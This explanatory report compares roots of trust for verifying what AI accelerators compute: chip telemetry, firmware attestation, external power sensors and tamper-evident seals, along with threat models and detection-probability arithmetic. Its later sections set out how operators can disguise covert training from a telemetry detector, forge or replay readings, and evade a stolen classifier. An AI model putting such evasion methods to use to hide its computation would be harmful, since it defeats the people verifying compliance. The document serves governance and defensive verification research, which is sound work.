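# Choosing a root of trust for verifying what AI hardware computed

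## What a root of trust is and why AI verification needs one

Verifying AI hardware means checking, from the outside, what a set of AI chips computed. Most of these chips, also called accelerators, are graphics processing units (GPUs), and companies and governments run thousands of them in data centers. Suppose the operator of one such cluster tells a regulator that its machines only serve an approved model, meaning they use it to answer users' requests. The regulator suspects that part of the cluster is training a new, undeclared model. An inspector couldn't tell by looking at the racks, which would look the same in either case.

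The operator can give the regulator its job logs, but its own software wrote them. It can also share power and utilization readings from the chips, which reach the regulator through an operating system that the operator administers. If it supplies a digitally signed statement of the software that the machines loaded, the regulator has to trust the chip that holds the signing key and the company that put the key there. The regulator could bring its own electricity meter, but the meter would be in the operator's building, and somebody would have to make sure that it was still clamped around the right cable a month later. A seal could help with that, provided that nobody can open and restore it unnoticed. Every check relies on another component, so at some point the regulator has to assume that one of them is trustworthy.

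In computer security, the prover owns or runs the hardware and makes claims about its use, and the verifier checks those claims without trusting the prover. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and influential proposal for monitoring AI chips, uses these terms and assumes that the prover is a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking a rule but breaks it only if it can still appear compliant. A check can work against such a prover if it makes discovery likely enough, even if cheating remains possible. Provers differ in what they control, from a tenant who rents a few machines to a state with influence over the chip factory.

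### Where the chain of checking ends

A root of trust is the component that the verifier assumes works correctly because nothing beneath it can check it. The *roots of trust* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". Under the international standard ISO/IEC 11889, quoted in the *root of trust* entry of the Estonian security glossary AKIT, the component must behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected".

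A root of trust is a component that somebody must vouch for because no evidence about it exists. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues define it this way in *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference description of how devices prove their state to one another. Their example is a device that starts up in three layers. Code in read-only memory runs first and measures the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system before starting it. The verifier receives separate claims about the bootloader and the operating system, each collected by the layer before. No layer measured the read-only code, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it. *RFC 9334* also distinguishes trust, a choice the verifier makes, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system and one reason for that choice.

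This problem predates AI chips. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a compiler (the program that turns source code into runnable code) that added a secret password to a login program, though the source code of both programs showed no sign of it. Thompson concluded that reading source code, however carefully, cannot protect a user from a compromised layer below it.

AI verification differs from most uses of these ideas in who owns the device. A company that checks the laptops on its network usually bought them, and it wants to know whether an outsider has corrupted them. A regulator, by contrast, is checking a machine owned by the party under suspicion. Birkholz and colleagues point out that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust a device on its own premises but distrust one that somebody else owns.

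A second term, the trusted computing base, covers all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it as all the protection mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. The root of trust is where checking starts, and the trusted computing base is usually much larger. In the three-layer example, the verifier may receive false readings even when the read-only code works correctly, if the operating system collects those readings and someone exploits a flaw in it.

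Engineers therefore try to keep the trusted computing base small. One method is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data from the machine's own operator. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes many of the standards in this field, explains that a TEE can remove the host operating system from the base. For AI work, the protection must also cover the accelerator, because data travel between it and the main processor.

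### Inside an accelerator server

In a current AI server, many components lie between a computation and an outside observer. NVIDIA's DGX B300, for example, has eight GPUs, each with 288 gigabytes of fast memory. Two ordinary processors act as the host computer, running the operating system, starting jobs and feeding data to the GPUs. Switch chips link the GPUs to each other, and eight 800-gigabit-per-second network cards link them to GPUs in other servers. Twelve power supplies power the server, which draws about 14.5 kilowatts. A small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, lets administrators manage the server remotely through its own network port, even when too few power supplies work for the server to start.

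The software comes in layers too. Firmware is low-level code stored on a component, such as a GPU or a network card. The operating system, the GPU driver and the monitoring programs run above it. NVIDIA ships these upper layers with the machine, and the operator administers them from then on.

The regulator's question depends on the difference between training and inference. A model consists of numbers called weights, sometimes many billions of them. Inference is the use of a finished model, and it requires only a forward pass, in which the chips combine an input with the weights to produce an output. A training step also begins with a forward pass. A backward pass then calculates the gradients, which describe how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, and an optimizer uses them to update the weights.

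The two extra phases, the backward pass and the optimizer update, leave physical traces. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*), so it consumes more energy. According to Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, memory speed probably limits the optimizer update more than arithmetic does, which makes it electrically quieter than the rest of the step.

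A large model's weights don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them into pieces called shards and put one on each chip. Training changes every shard at every step, and the chips have to exchange gradients as they go. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) bases one of its proposals on this exchange. The proposal gives a group of chips a connection to the outside with enough bandwidth for the text of users' requests and answers but too little for training gradients.

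A side channel is a physical trace of a computation, such as current, heat or radio emission, that reveals something about it. Most of the literature treats side channels as a means of attack. Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who used them to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, and others who reconstructed users' text. Defenders can use side channels too. Gargiulo and Kulp's examples include using electromagnetic emissions to detect abnormal programs on small embedded devices and magnetic leakage to catch covert cryptocurrency mining on GPUs.

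### Four candidates

Software telemetry is data that the chip reports through software, such as power, temperature and utilization. Rahman and Tajdari used nine such readings, sampled once a second through NVIDIA's management library, NVML. Sensors and counters on the GPU produce the readings, and a program on the host computer collects and forwards them, so anyone who controls the host's software could change or replace them. The operator has that control, but a tenant who rents time on the machine normally does not.

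With firmware attestation, the evidence is a record of which firmware and software the device loaded. The chip generates this record and signs it with a key that nobody else is supposed to hold, so a remote verifier can detect whether someone altered it in transit. To falsify the record, a prover would need the key, a way to corrupt the part of the chip that measures what was loaded, or help from the company that makes the chip or approves its firmware.

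Independent physical sensors measure a side channel outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around a single GPU's power cables, and others have proposed measuring whole racks or buildings. The verifier owns the instrument and reads it without going through the operator's software. But the operator still decides what runs on the chip, so it can change the signal by running the computation differently. It may also be able to access the instrument, which is why Gargiulo and Kulp want tamper-resistant mechanisms to protect the readout.

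Tamper-evident enclosures and seals are cases, packaging or closures built so that interference leaves a detectable mark, though they do not prevent it. An inspector checks the material for marks on site or after transport to a neutral place. An intact seal supports other evidence of what the chips computed, such as a log stored on the chip or a probe on a cable, but provides no such evidence by itself. A person with physical access could repair or replace the seal well enough to deceive the inspector. Some designs are also tamper-responding, meaning they destroy their secrets or shut down when they sense interference. Scher and Thiergart describe one in which a secure processor monitors an AI chip from within an enclosure that could destroy the chip if someone tampers with it.

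### Who wants such checks

Cloud providers have a direct interest in verification because several proposals would make them keep records of large training runs on their machines. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report any run above 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. A customer could try to stay below such a threshold by splitting one run among several providers. Rahman and Tajdari observe that defending against this depends on each provider recognizing training on its own hardware. The Trusted Computing Group reports that cloud customers, for their part, now expect continuous remote proof that the machines running their work are genuine and behave correctly.

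Export-control authorities start with the narrower question of where the chips are. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, written for Georgetown's CSET, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The proposed Chip Security Act responds to this smuggling. An amendment text filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would require exported chips to carry a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them. In mid-November, the act was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

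The most demanding users would be the parties to an international agreement on AI, which does not yet exist. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can confirm that rivals do the same. They say a verifier must confirm both that declared uses of AI chips are what the prover says they are and that no large undeclared uses exist, whether in known data centers or hidden ones. The regulator in the opening example must likewise confirm that the approved model is the one in service and that no chips are left over for anything else.

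In 2023, Shavit proposed a verification scheme for use by both domestic regulators and rival governments. Firmware on each chip would briefly halt the work at random moments, copy the weights in memory, and store a hash of them, a short fingerprint that in practice only the same data can reproduce. The prover would keep a record of every training run, including the data and settings, and would have to show that the weights behind each fingerprint came from one of the recorded runs. The verifier would monitor the chip supply chain to learn which chips exist, and inspectors would examine a random sample of them.

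Inspectors can keep the work manageable by checking a random sample of chips. If a share *q* of the prover's chips carries evidence of a forbidden run, *s* random inspections miss all of it with probability about (1 − *q*)<sup>*s*</sup>. With evidence on one chip in a hundred, 230 inspections give a 90% chance of finding some. Shavit estimated that for runs of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations and a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as NVIDIA's H100, about 232 inspectors could do the work, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

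Shavit would have preferred chips to report their logs remotely, with attestation to guarantee the reports, rather than have inspectors read them, and thought this might deter most provers. But the prover has unlimited physical access to its own chips, and hardware security specialists generally accept that such access can defeat a chip's attestation and firmware checks. Shavit therefore proposed that inspectors also look for physical damage, and suggested tamper-evident packaging to make the damage harder to hide.

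## Stating the claim and the chip owner's powers

Shavit's 2023 scheme is designed to verify that no chip took part in an unrecorded training run, even if the chips' owner can open the machines but wants to appear compliant. A verifier who needs to know less, or who faces a weaker opponent, can often use simpler hardware. The verifier therefore needs to define the claim and the opponent before choosing a root of trust. Amodo, which makes verification hardware, makes a similar point about claims in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. It reports that some tools can check several rules while others suit only a single claim, so it wants companies and governments to decide which claims matter most.

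### What the verifier wants to know

Claims about AI hardware fall into roughly five kinds, which need different amounts of evidence. Claims about which chips are present and where they are need the least. Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify these claims immediately by sending inspectors to count the chips in each data center and install cameras to check that none leave. A chip could also prove its location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, which would time its replies. Neither method requires the verifier to know what the chips are computing.

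The verifier has to observe the chips at work or limit what they can do to find out whether they train models or only serve them. One way to limit them is the narrow outside connection that Scher and Thiergart proposed. A single visit isn't enough, because the operator can start a different job an hour later. Scher and Thiergart would not monitor data centers too small for a large training run. But they warn that developers could spread one run over several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so even fairly small sites may need monitoring.

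Checking a limit on the amount of computation requires a total across every chip for the whole period. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such limits for training, under a coalition led by the United States and China that would track chips and verify their use. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computation, and its division between training and inference, among what verifiers can check now or in the near future. In one method, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the verifier confirms the entries in a register of everything the chips did. The data center then has to show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

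Suppose a data center runs 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and the verifier can confirm 700,000 of them. If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, the chips could have performed about 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in the unconfirmed 20,000 chip-hours. That is less than a thousandth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which the former US executive order required a report. With 1.4 million chips, the same proportion of unconfirmed chip-hours could hide a run of that size.

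Verifying which model ran is harder, because two models of similar size can place much the same load on the chips. The verifier needs evidence that links an output to particular weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes progress toward producing this evidence with a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a computation was carried out correctly, which need not reveal secret data used in it. The provider first commits to one model and can then prove that this model produced a given response. A customer could use such a proof to detect whether a routing service had secretly substituted a cheaper model. A regulator would need more evidence, because a valid proof for one response doesn't rule out a different model running on neighboring chips.

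Claims about a computation's purpose usually need the most evidence. The same approved model can write software for a customer, help someone commit fraud, or help its developer build a more capable successor, and the chips do similar work each time. To tell these uses apart, somebody has to examine the content, which the prover usually wants to keep private.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their computing between serving customers, research that improves AI capabilities, and other uses. To support these figures, a company would log the chip-hours, chip type and time window of every workload. For research jobs it would also record the owner, the code and the data sets. For inference it would record the model, the amount of text and, unless an agreement with the customer ruled it out, a transcript.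 Dean and Larsen find capabilities research hard to define precisely. They say their baseline method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

Most of these claims also depend on a reliable count of the chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) therefore wants auditors to look for hidden computing as well as check the declared uses. Baker and colleagues set the same two tasks for a treaty.

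Researchers disagree about how detailed the evidence must be. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects that totals, such as the number of operations in a training run or the share of computing that goes to inference, reveal too little to catch covert development. Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every forward pass instead. Cankaya treats an approved model doing forbidden work as the hardest violation to detect, and argues that a system able to catch it would also catch unapproved models and covert training, provided the verifier re-runs samples of the work to explain the recorded network traffic. Dean and Larsen accept totals backed by detailed logs, but they are writing about companies that report to auditors under domestic law, whereas Cankaya has rival states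 in mind.

### Inference only, or training limits as well

In 2026, the main disagreement over claims was whether to concentrate on inference. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes the two options. In inference-only verification, the verifier establishes that the monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models, which could support a worldwide pause on training. In training verification, some training continues, and the verifier checks that it complies with agreed restrictions, such as a cap on operations.

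Lui observes growing interest in verifying inference before training. *AI 2040*, a scenario by Larsen, Dean and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, recommends an international deal to develop advanced AI slowly. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the deal would begin with a pause on all new training runs, probably using inference-only verification. Verified training would follow.

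One argument for this order is that a pause is easier to verify than a cap, because any training violates a pause. Under a cap, the verifier has to measure the permitted training and also notice a second run beside it. A commenter in the online discussion of Cankaya's paper, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute*, recommends starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready.

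David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. With working verification tools, the data centers could run again.

Lui warns against staking most technical and political effort on inference-only verification, while not disputing its value. Such verification can't support an agreement that lets some training continue, at least not on the chips that do the training. A pause may also be temporary. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a complete and permanent pause as almost certain to fall apart within a few years or decades. If inference-only tools were all that governments had developed by then, they couldn't verify any training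 limits that replaced the pause.

Another difficulty is that inference can be part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to make many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and training then strengthens whatever worked. Dean and Larsen's logs would therefore record whether the output of each inference job feeds back into training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes restrictions on data centers that would, among other things, stop developers from secretly collecting rollouts. It estimates that any one of several such restrictions would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that developers would need at least a year to work around them unless AI greatly sped up the research. Governments could use that year to improve their verification tools.

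Lifland raises a different objection, which applies to any rule that only delays training runs. Researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay, and these could cause a sudden jump in capability once training resumed, or other developers could obtain them. Lifland therefore wants auditors to verify how a company divides its computing among all uses, including research. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) adds that capability increasingly comes from how developers deploy a model, for example by using more computation for each answer, which a cap on training doesn't cover.

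For a short and complete pause, inference-only verification looks like the better investment, because the claim to check is simpler and data centers could keep serving customers. An agreement meant to last for years would probably also need training verification, which will take longer to develop.

### Four levels of owner

Rahman and Tajdari describe two kinds of evader. A cloud tenant rents time on someone else's GPUs and controls only its own programs. A hardware operator controls all the software and the job schedule. To rely on an operator's telemetry, Rahman and Tajdari need two guarantees that software can't provide: the operator can't switch off the readings or alter them in the hardware, and it can't feed invented readings to the monitor.

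They count owners and operators as one group, but choosing a root of trust is easier if we separate control of the software from physical access to the machine, because some operators rent space in a building where another company's staff handle the equipment. The most powerful owners can also influence how the manufacturer makes the equipment. These distinctions give the four levels in the table below, each of which includes the powers of the levels above it.

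| Owner level | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Renting tenant | Its own programs | A developer that rents cloud GPUs |
| Operator controlling the software | The operating system, drivers, monitoring programs and job schedule | A company that runs servers remotely |
| Owner with physical access | The chips, cables and any instrument in the building | A company with its own data center |
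| State-backed owner | Some of the firms that make or supply the equipment | A government working with its domestic companies |

Cankaya's working paper assumes a prover at the highest level, a government that colludes with all its domestic companies and has some of the most advanced hacking capabilities in the world. Cankaya doubts that either side would trust commercial vendors to resist a foreign government, let alone the vendors' own. Scher and Thiergart also assume well-resourced states, so they expect it would be difficult to classify chip activity from measures such as power consumption.

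The chip owner's assumed level of power can completely change whether a mechanism is judged adequate. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting inference, and found that fifteen build on technology already in commercial use. Those fifteen were ready only if the party running the model cooperates and its users have low or medium capabilities. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. The United Nations' list of what verifiers can check today is easier to accept if the party being checked is a cooperative company rather than a rival government.

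A cloud provider that checks its own customers can assume its opponent is a tenant, since it controls everything beneath the tenant's software. A domestic regulator usually faces an owner with physical access to the chips, though the threat of fines and prosecution may keep that owner honest. Parties to a treaty have to assume their opponent is a state. If a verifier assumes too weak an opponent, its evidence may be worthless, but defending against a state when the opponent is a tenant wastes money and gives inspectors access they don't need.

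### Four questions about the trusted component

The owner's level determines which parts of a verification system the owner could corrupt. The verifier can ask four questions about a root of trust to find out whether it is one of those parts.

- Who made it? A manufacturer can build in a weakness, and a government may be able to order one. Cankaya would not trust any chip-based device, even after an inspection, unless the party relying on it had made and assembled it domestically.
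- Who can touch it? Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of who enters the data center and which devices they handle, and considers seals a helpful extra layer that probably can't stop a highly capable opponent.
- Who holds its keys? A valid signature shows only that someone with the key produced it. In Scher and Thiergart's example of a chip that reports its own location, anyone who extracted the chip's private key could make it appear to be somewhere else.
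- Who reads its output, and by what route? Accurate readings are of little use if the prover can replace them on the way to the verifier, which is why Rahman and Tajdari need a protected channel for their telemetry.

The prover will ask the same questions. Cankaya assumes that the verifier, too, may be a hostile government that wants to steal the model's weights, code and training data. If the verifier built the monitoring device, the verifier can be confident about who made it, but the prover has a reason to keep it out of the building. Access to the device's output causes a similar conflict. In Cankaya's proposal, the verifier's radio and sound sensors would send out only an alarm. Cankaya designed the whole system to avoid any digital chip that both sides would have to trust.

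### Why the verifier needn't catch everything

If verification had to make cheating impossible, few of these components would pass against a state. Shavit's covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to get away with it, is easier to deal with. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell set out this model in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. As Cankaya summarizes it, the prover has no reason to cheat when

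*P* × *C* > *G*

where *P* is the probability of detection, *C* is the cost of getting caught and *G* is the expected gain from cheating. If a company could gain $10 million by cheating and would lose $50 million if caught, any detection probability above 20% is enough to deter it.

A covert adversary fails as soon as one attempt is discovered, whereas an openly hostile attacker can try as often as it likes, so the defender has to stop every attempt. Disabling the monitoring equipment would expose a covert adversary, because the verifier would notice that the records had stopped. The adversary would have to make the equipment produce plausible false records, and the verifier can add checks until the attempt is no longer worth the risk.

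This argument is weaker when the stakes are very high. A government that expects a decisive strategic advantage may value the gain above any penalty others could impose, in which case even the certainty of being caught won't deter it. Cankaya also points out that a state could test an attack in secret on a replica of the monitoring system and wait to use it until it worked reliably. The attack would still have to get past every layer of the real system at the same time, on every attempt.

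Random sampling is the cheapest way to raise *P*. The calculation behind Shavit's chip inspections works for individual workloads too. If a share *p* of them breaks the rules and the verifier checks *n* at random, the probability of catching at least one violation is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the prover cheats on 1% of its workloads, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of catching it. If it cheats on 0.1%, the verifier needs 3,000 checks for the same chance. As a rule of thumb, the verifier needs about 3/*p* checks, where *p* is the fraction of workloads on which the prover cheats.

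Three hundred checks work about as well for a billion workloads as for a million, so the verifier can leave the vast majority unexamined. Cankaya expects automated systems to screen millions of workloads a day. If they checked one million, a prover that broke the rules in three workloads per million would face a 95% chance of detection each day. It could still get away with an occasional violation. Cankaya accepts this because the system only has to make evasion either very likely to be detected or too small to matter, but doesn't specify how much covert computing would matter.

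The formula assumes that each check detects any violation in the workload it samples. If a check detects only half of the violations it examines, 300 checks catch a 1% cheating rate with a probability of 78%, and the verifier needs about 600 to get back to 95%. More sampling doesn't help with kinds of violation the check can't detect at all, or with work on hidden chips, which never enters the sample. The prover also mustn't be able to predict the selection or rewrite its records afterward, so Cankaya's proposal requires the prover to hand over fingerprints of all its records before it learns which ones the verifier will examine.

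### Fault or fraud

A failed check doesn't prove cheating. If the verifier re-runs a workload and the result doesn't match the recorded fingerprint, the prover may have falsified the record, but a cosmic ray may also have flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software may have handled an unusual case incorrectly. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem.

False alarms become a bigger problem as the number of checks grows. Suppose the false-alarm rate, the share of permitted workloads that fail a check, is 1%. An honest prover will then have about three failures in 300 checks, as many as a prover that had no false alarms but cheated on 1% of its work. With 3,000 checks, there will be about 30 false alarms, and cheating on 0.1% of workloads will add only about three more failures.

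If a cheater can pass off its violations as malfunctions, the threat of detection deters it much less. Suppose the company with $10 million to gain faces a 95% chance of a failed check, but the verifier can prove fraud in only one in five failed checks. The chance that the company will pay the penalty is then 19%, just below the 20% needed to deter it. But treating every technical error as a deliberate violation would soon destroy an agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

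Intent may be unclear even when a company's figures are plainly wrong. Dean and Larsen note that a company can misclassify research without meaning to deceive anyone, and that employees may conspire without its leaders knowing. They want each published account to include an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

For a treaty, Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms it typically produces and what causes them. The two sides would also agree in advance on a series of steps, each involving more disclosure and closer investigation than the last, that reliably ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. Cankaya hasn't worked out this procedure and asks what its designers could learn from the verification of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

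## Software telemetry reported by the chip

Data center operators already collect readings from their GPUs, mainly to find faults and control power use. A verifier could use the same readings at almost no extra cost and without seeing anyone's model or data. But the readings come from the prover's own machines, so their value depends on how they reach the verifier and who could change them along the way.

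### From the sensor to the verifier

Rahman and Tajdari's detector uses nine readings from NVML, NVIDIA's management library:

- power draw and temperature
- utilization of the GPU and of its memory, as percentages
- the amount of memory in use
- the clock speeds of the processing units and the memory
- the traffic in each direction over PCIe, the link between the GPU and the host computer

According to Rahman and Tajdari, every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation provides these readings, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the job. The readings show how hard the chip is working, so they could help show whether it is training a model. They can't identify the model or the purpose of the work.

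NVIDIA publishes little about how accurate its chips' power and energy readings are. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's stated accuracy of ±5% applies to power readings on two old chip generations, Fermi and Kepler, and that the company gives no figure for the energy counter on the A100's generation. Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's power readings with those of a smart plug over 49 runs on a desktop computer. On ordinary workloads, power draw at the wall rose by about 0.97 watts for each additional watt NVML reported, and the rest of the machine drew roughly 76 watts. The readings were therefore reasonably accurate, at least on one desktop GPU that nobody had tampered with.

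NVIDIA's *Architecture*, part of the documentation for its Fleet Intelligence monitoring service, describes the route a reading takes:

1. The GPU produces the value.
2. The driver on the host computer reads it.
3. NVML passes it to DCGM, NVIDIA's program for managing data center GPUs.
4. A monitoring agent, a small program that usually runs on the same host, collects it.
5. The agent can send it to a remote service or write it to a file.

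Only the first step takes place inside the GPU, and the rest normally run on the operator's host. According to NVIDIA's *Configuration*, the operator controls which components the agent monitors, which data it exports and how often, with a default of one export a minute. These controls are sensible in a tool that a company runs for its own benefit, but a verifier who doesn't trust that company would have to include the whole software stack in the trusted computing base.

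*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even NVIDIA's H100 has no built-in sealed log that could expose changes made to telemetry after it leaves the chip, and that a host with administrator privileges can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters.

### How well the readings reveal training

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether genuine readings can reveal training that someone has tried to disguise. They carried out 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 421 of them disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the other 185 included scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

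They divided the once-a-second readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as average power, its variability and any repeating pattern. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, then estimated the probability that the window showed training. Changes over time matter because inference can look like training in a single snapshot. On one H100 model, 101 of 286 inference and other forward-pass configurations had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training.

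The detector classified 98.2% of windows correctly on runs it hadn't seen. It recognized 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. After learning from any eight of the nine GPU models, it was more than 99% accurate on the remaining one.

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises aimed at the current detector's weaknesses, then retrained the detector on them. After training on a disguise, the detector caught it every time. A regulator will also meet disguises that nobody has catalogued, so Rahman and Tajdari repeatedly left one disguise out of the training data and tested the detector on it. The table shows detection rates for each round's new disguises before retraining, and for the disguises left out afterward.

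| Round | Type of disguise | Before the defender responded | Unseen disguises, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altered usage levels | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Reduced memory use or imitation of other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training presented as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of earlier disguises | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Training spread across GPUs | 71–100% | 100% |
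| 5 | Designed with knowledge of the detector's internals | 6–100% | 43–87% |

In the fifth round, the evader could examine the fourth-round detector and escaped it up to 94% of the time. Retraining the detector on other disguises from the fifth round raised detection to 87% for training that updated the full model, but only to 43% for LoRA, which adjusts a small number of parameters.

Rahman and Tajdari compare this round to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier, which they call a disaster scenario. It may be more likely than that label suggests, because they have released their classifier, and a regulator that used it unchanged would give every evader the same advantage. A privately trained version would be harder to study, though a capable state might still steal it.

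The results for training on several GPUs are more encouraging, and they matter more for governance because large models need many chips. An evader using several GPUs also has to hide the traffic between them. After retraining, the detector caught at least 99.6% of the disguised multi-GPU training in each family of disguises left out of its training data.

The experiments used no more than eight GPUs in one server, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. The evaders wrote their disguises in PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, and didn't try custom low-level GPU code. The permitted work didn't include serving many users at once, which is most of what a large inference data center would do. The detection and false-alarm rates may therefore not hold in such a data center.

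### Ten thousand chips that are not training

Suppose a regulator monitors 10,000 chips, none of which is training. With a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, the detector will flag about 306 of them in each 30-second window. A day has 2,880 windows, so the detector will produce about 881,000 false flags a day, or about 88 per chip.

Nobody could investigate that many, so the regulator would have to combine windows. It might investigate a chip only if the detector flagged more than half of its windows in an hour. This works if the errors occur at random, because an average chip will then have fewer than four flagged windows out of 120, and almost none will reach 60. But if the detector consistently mistakes certain permitted jobs for training, the same chips will stay flagged for as long as those jobs run. In the worst case, the detector would wrongly flag the same 306 chips all day, and combining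 windows wouldn't rule out any of them.

Rahman and Tajdari give the rate per window, so it doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. They found no errors in a separate test on undisguised runs, using GPU models that weren't new to the detector. The regulator would need to measure the rate again on the jobs its own data centers run.

Suppose another 100 chips are secretly training. At the detection rate from the main test, the detector flags 99 of them in a given window and wrongly flags the same 306 chips as before, so about one flag in four is correct. If the evader uses the disguise that is hardest to detect, the detector flags only 43 of the 100, and about one flag in eight is correct.

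The regulator can reduce the false alarms by requiring a higher probability before it flags a window, but it will then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms than a cloud provider, which doesn't want to accuse legitimate customers.

### Forged and replayed readings

All these figures assume genuine readings. For a hardware operator, they therefore depend on Rahman and Tajdari's assumptions that the operator can neither tamper with the readings nor inject false ones.

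These assumptions include most of what the regulator wants to check. The regulator monitors the operator because it doubts the operator's account of its chips, and the telemetry readings are part of that account. Even a perfectly accurate detector would give the wrong answer if the operator fabricated readings for a job that never ran.

False readings can be forged or replayed. A forged reading is a value the GPU never produced, or a genuine one that somebody has altered. A replayed reading is a genuine one recorded earlier, during permitted work, and presented as current. A digital signature made with a key inside the GPU would expose a reading altered after signing, but not a replay, because the old reading also has a valid signature. To detect replays, the verifier would also need to send a fresh random number, called a nonce, for the GPU to include in each signed report.

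Rahman and Tajdari recommend both the signature and the nonce. They also want a protected path from the counters to the monitoring software, because a signature is no help if the value was falsified before it was signed. In addition, they want proof that nobody has replaced the detector with a more permissive one. They present these protections as requirements for future hardware and say their result moves the question from machine learning to hardware security.

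Training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text because of the backward pass, and no disguise can avoid this while still training the model in the same way. This limits what the chip can do without drawing power, but the host can still report any number.

A measurement from outside the host's software could expose the difference. In the smart-plug test, several disguises made the host's CPU work hard. The power drawn by everything except the GPU rose to 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary machine-learning and scientific jobs. NVML missed the increase because it reports only the GPU's power. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) points out that an observer can measure electrical signals of this kind without the operator's cooperation.

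### Richer counters and timed puzzles

One way to improve telemetry is to collect more detail. WAVE, a system presented at the ASPLOS 2026 computer architecture conference, uses counters from Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's profiler for diagnosing slow code. The counters cover individual kernels, the small programs that make up a GPU job. WAVE uses them to check whether the running model is consistent with the size the provider claims.

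The code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, contains tests on three types of GPU. In one set of tests, the provider claims to serve a model of at least a certain size. WAVE should reject the claim if the stated minimum is 25% above the real size and accept it if the minimum is 25% below. This check would help a customer who suspects that a provider has substituted a smaller, cheaper model. A second set tests claims about a maximum size, including cases in which the provider tries to make a large model look smaller.

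According to Rahman and Tajdari, WAVE identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy using 24 counters, but adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time. A one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. That rules out continuous monitoring of a busy data center, though a verifier might accept the delay for an occasional sample. WAVE's accuracy isn't directly comparable with the 98.2% for training detection, because WAVE distinguishes between kinds of inference.

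WAVE shows that detailed counters can support claims about model size, which the nine basic readings weren't used to check. However, the profiler runs on the host computer, where a hardware operator could falsify the counters, so WAVE needs the same protection from false readings as the basic readings do.

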